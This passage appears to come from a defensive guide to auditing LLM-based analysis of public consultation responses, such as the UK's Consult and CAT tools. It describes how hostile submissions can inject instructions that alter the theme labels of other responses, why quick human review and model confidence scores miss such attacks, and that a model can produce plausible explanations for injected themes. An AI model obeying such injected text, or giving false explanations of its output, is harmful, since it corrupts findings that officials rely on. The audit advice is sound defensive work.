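People are good at spotting output that looks wrong, such as an advertisement, a garbled theme or a one-sentence summary. A reviewer who compares a response with its labels can also correct individual errors. In the Consult evaluation, reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, so they noticed missing labels as well as false ones.

But the reviewers worked quickly, taking a median of 19 seconds per response and longer on long responses. Nineteen seconds may be enough to check whether a short comment mentions parking, but not whether a cited study exists. A reviewer who sees one response at a time also cannot recognise a flood of differently worded comments, because each looks like an ordinary opinion with the right label. If a hostile text has changed the labels of other responses in the same prompt, the reviewer will see what look like unrelated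 mistakes.

An operator can also test the reviewers, for example by putting 50 deliberate errors among 1,000 labels and counting how many they correct. If half of the reviewers start with the tool's labels and the other half with empty boxes, the difference between the groups' final labels shows how much the tool influences them. The operator should also remove a theme from the approved list to see whether anyone notices.

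The probabilities that a model gives its labels are a poor guide to which labels people should check. The Department for Transport found that these probabilities were near certainty every time, even when reviewers disagreed. CAT instead shows a range around each theme's percentage. This range reflects how much the percentage would vary with a different sample of responses, so it does not account for attacks or consistent model errors.

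### Records for a later audit

If someone later suspects an attack, an auditor has to find out where the output changed. For this, the operator should keep:

- the original submissions and files, with the time and route of arrival
- every deletion or grouping of submissions, with the reason
- the order and batch in which the model received each submission
- the exact prompts, code, model version and settings
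- the raw output of every step, including failed attempts and repeats
- the list of themes before and after human editing, and who changed it
- the reviewers' corrections to individual labels

Batch records are especially useful for finding injections. If "emergency access" disappears from only one batch's list of topics, the auditor can search the 50 submissions in that batch instead of the whole consultation.

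CAT keeps a trail from each final theme back to the lists it came from, with a comment from the model explaining each step. The trail is better evidence than the comments, because a model can write a plausible explanation for a theme that came from an injection.

The model version has to be precise. DSIT gives "2024-02-01" as the version for Consult, but this is the version of the programming interface, not of GPT-4o. Even with the exact version, an auditor may be unable to repeat the run if the provider has withdrawn the model, so the saved outputs may be the only evidence. Changing the model also makes old test results unreliable. The Department for Transport had to rewrite and re-evaluate CAT's prompts when it upgraded its models. An operator should also repeat the attack tests when it changes models.
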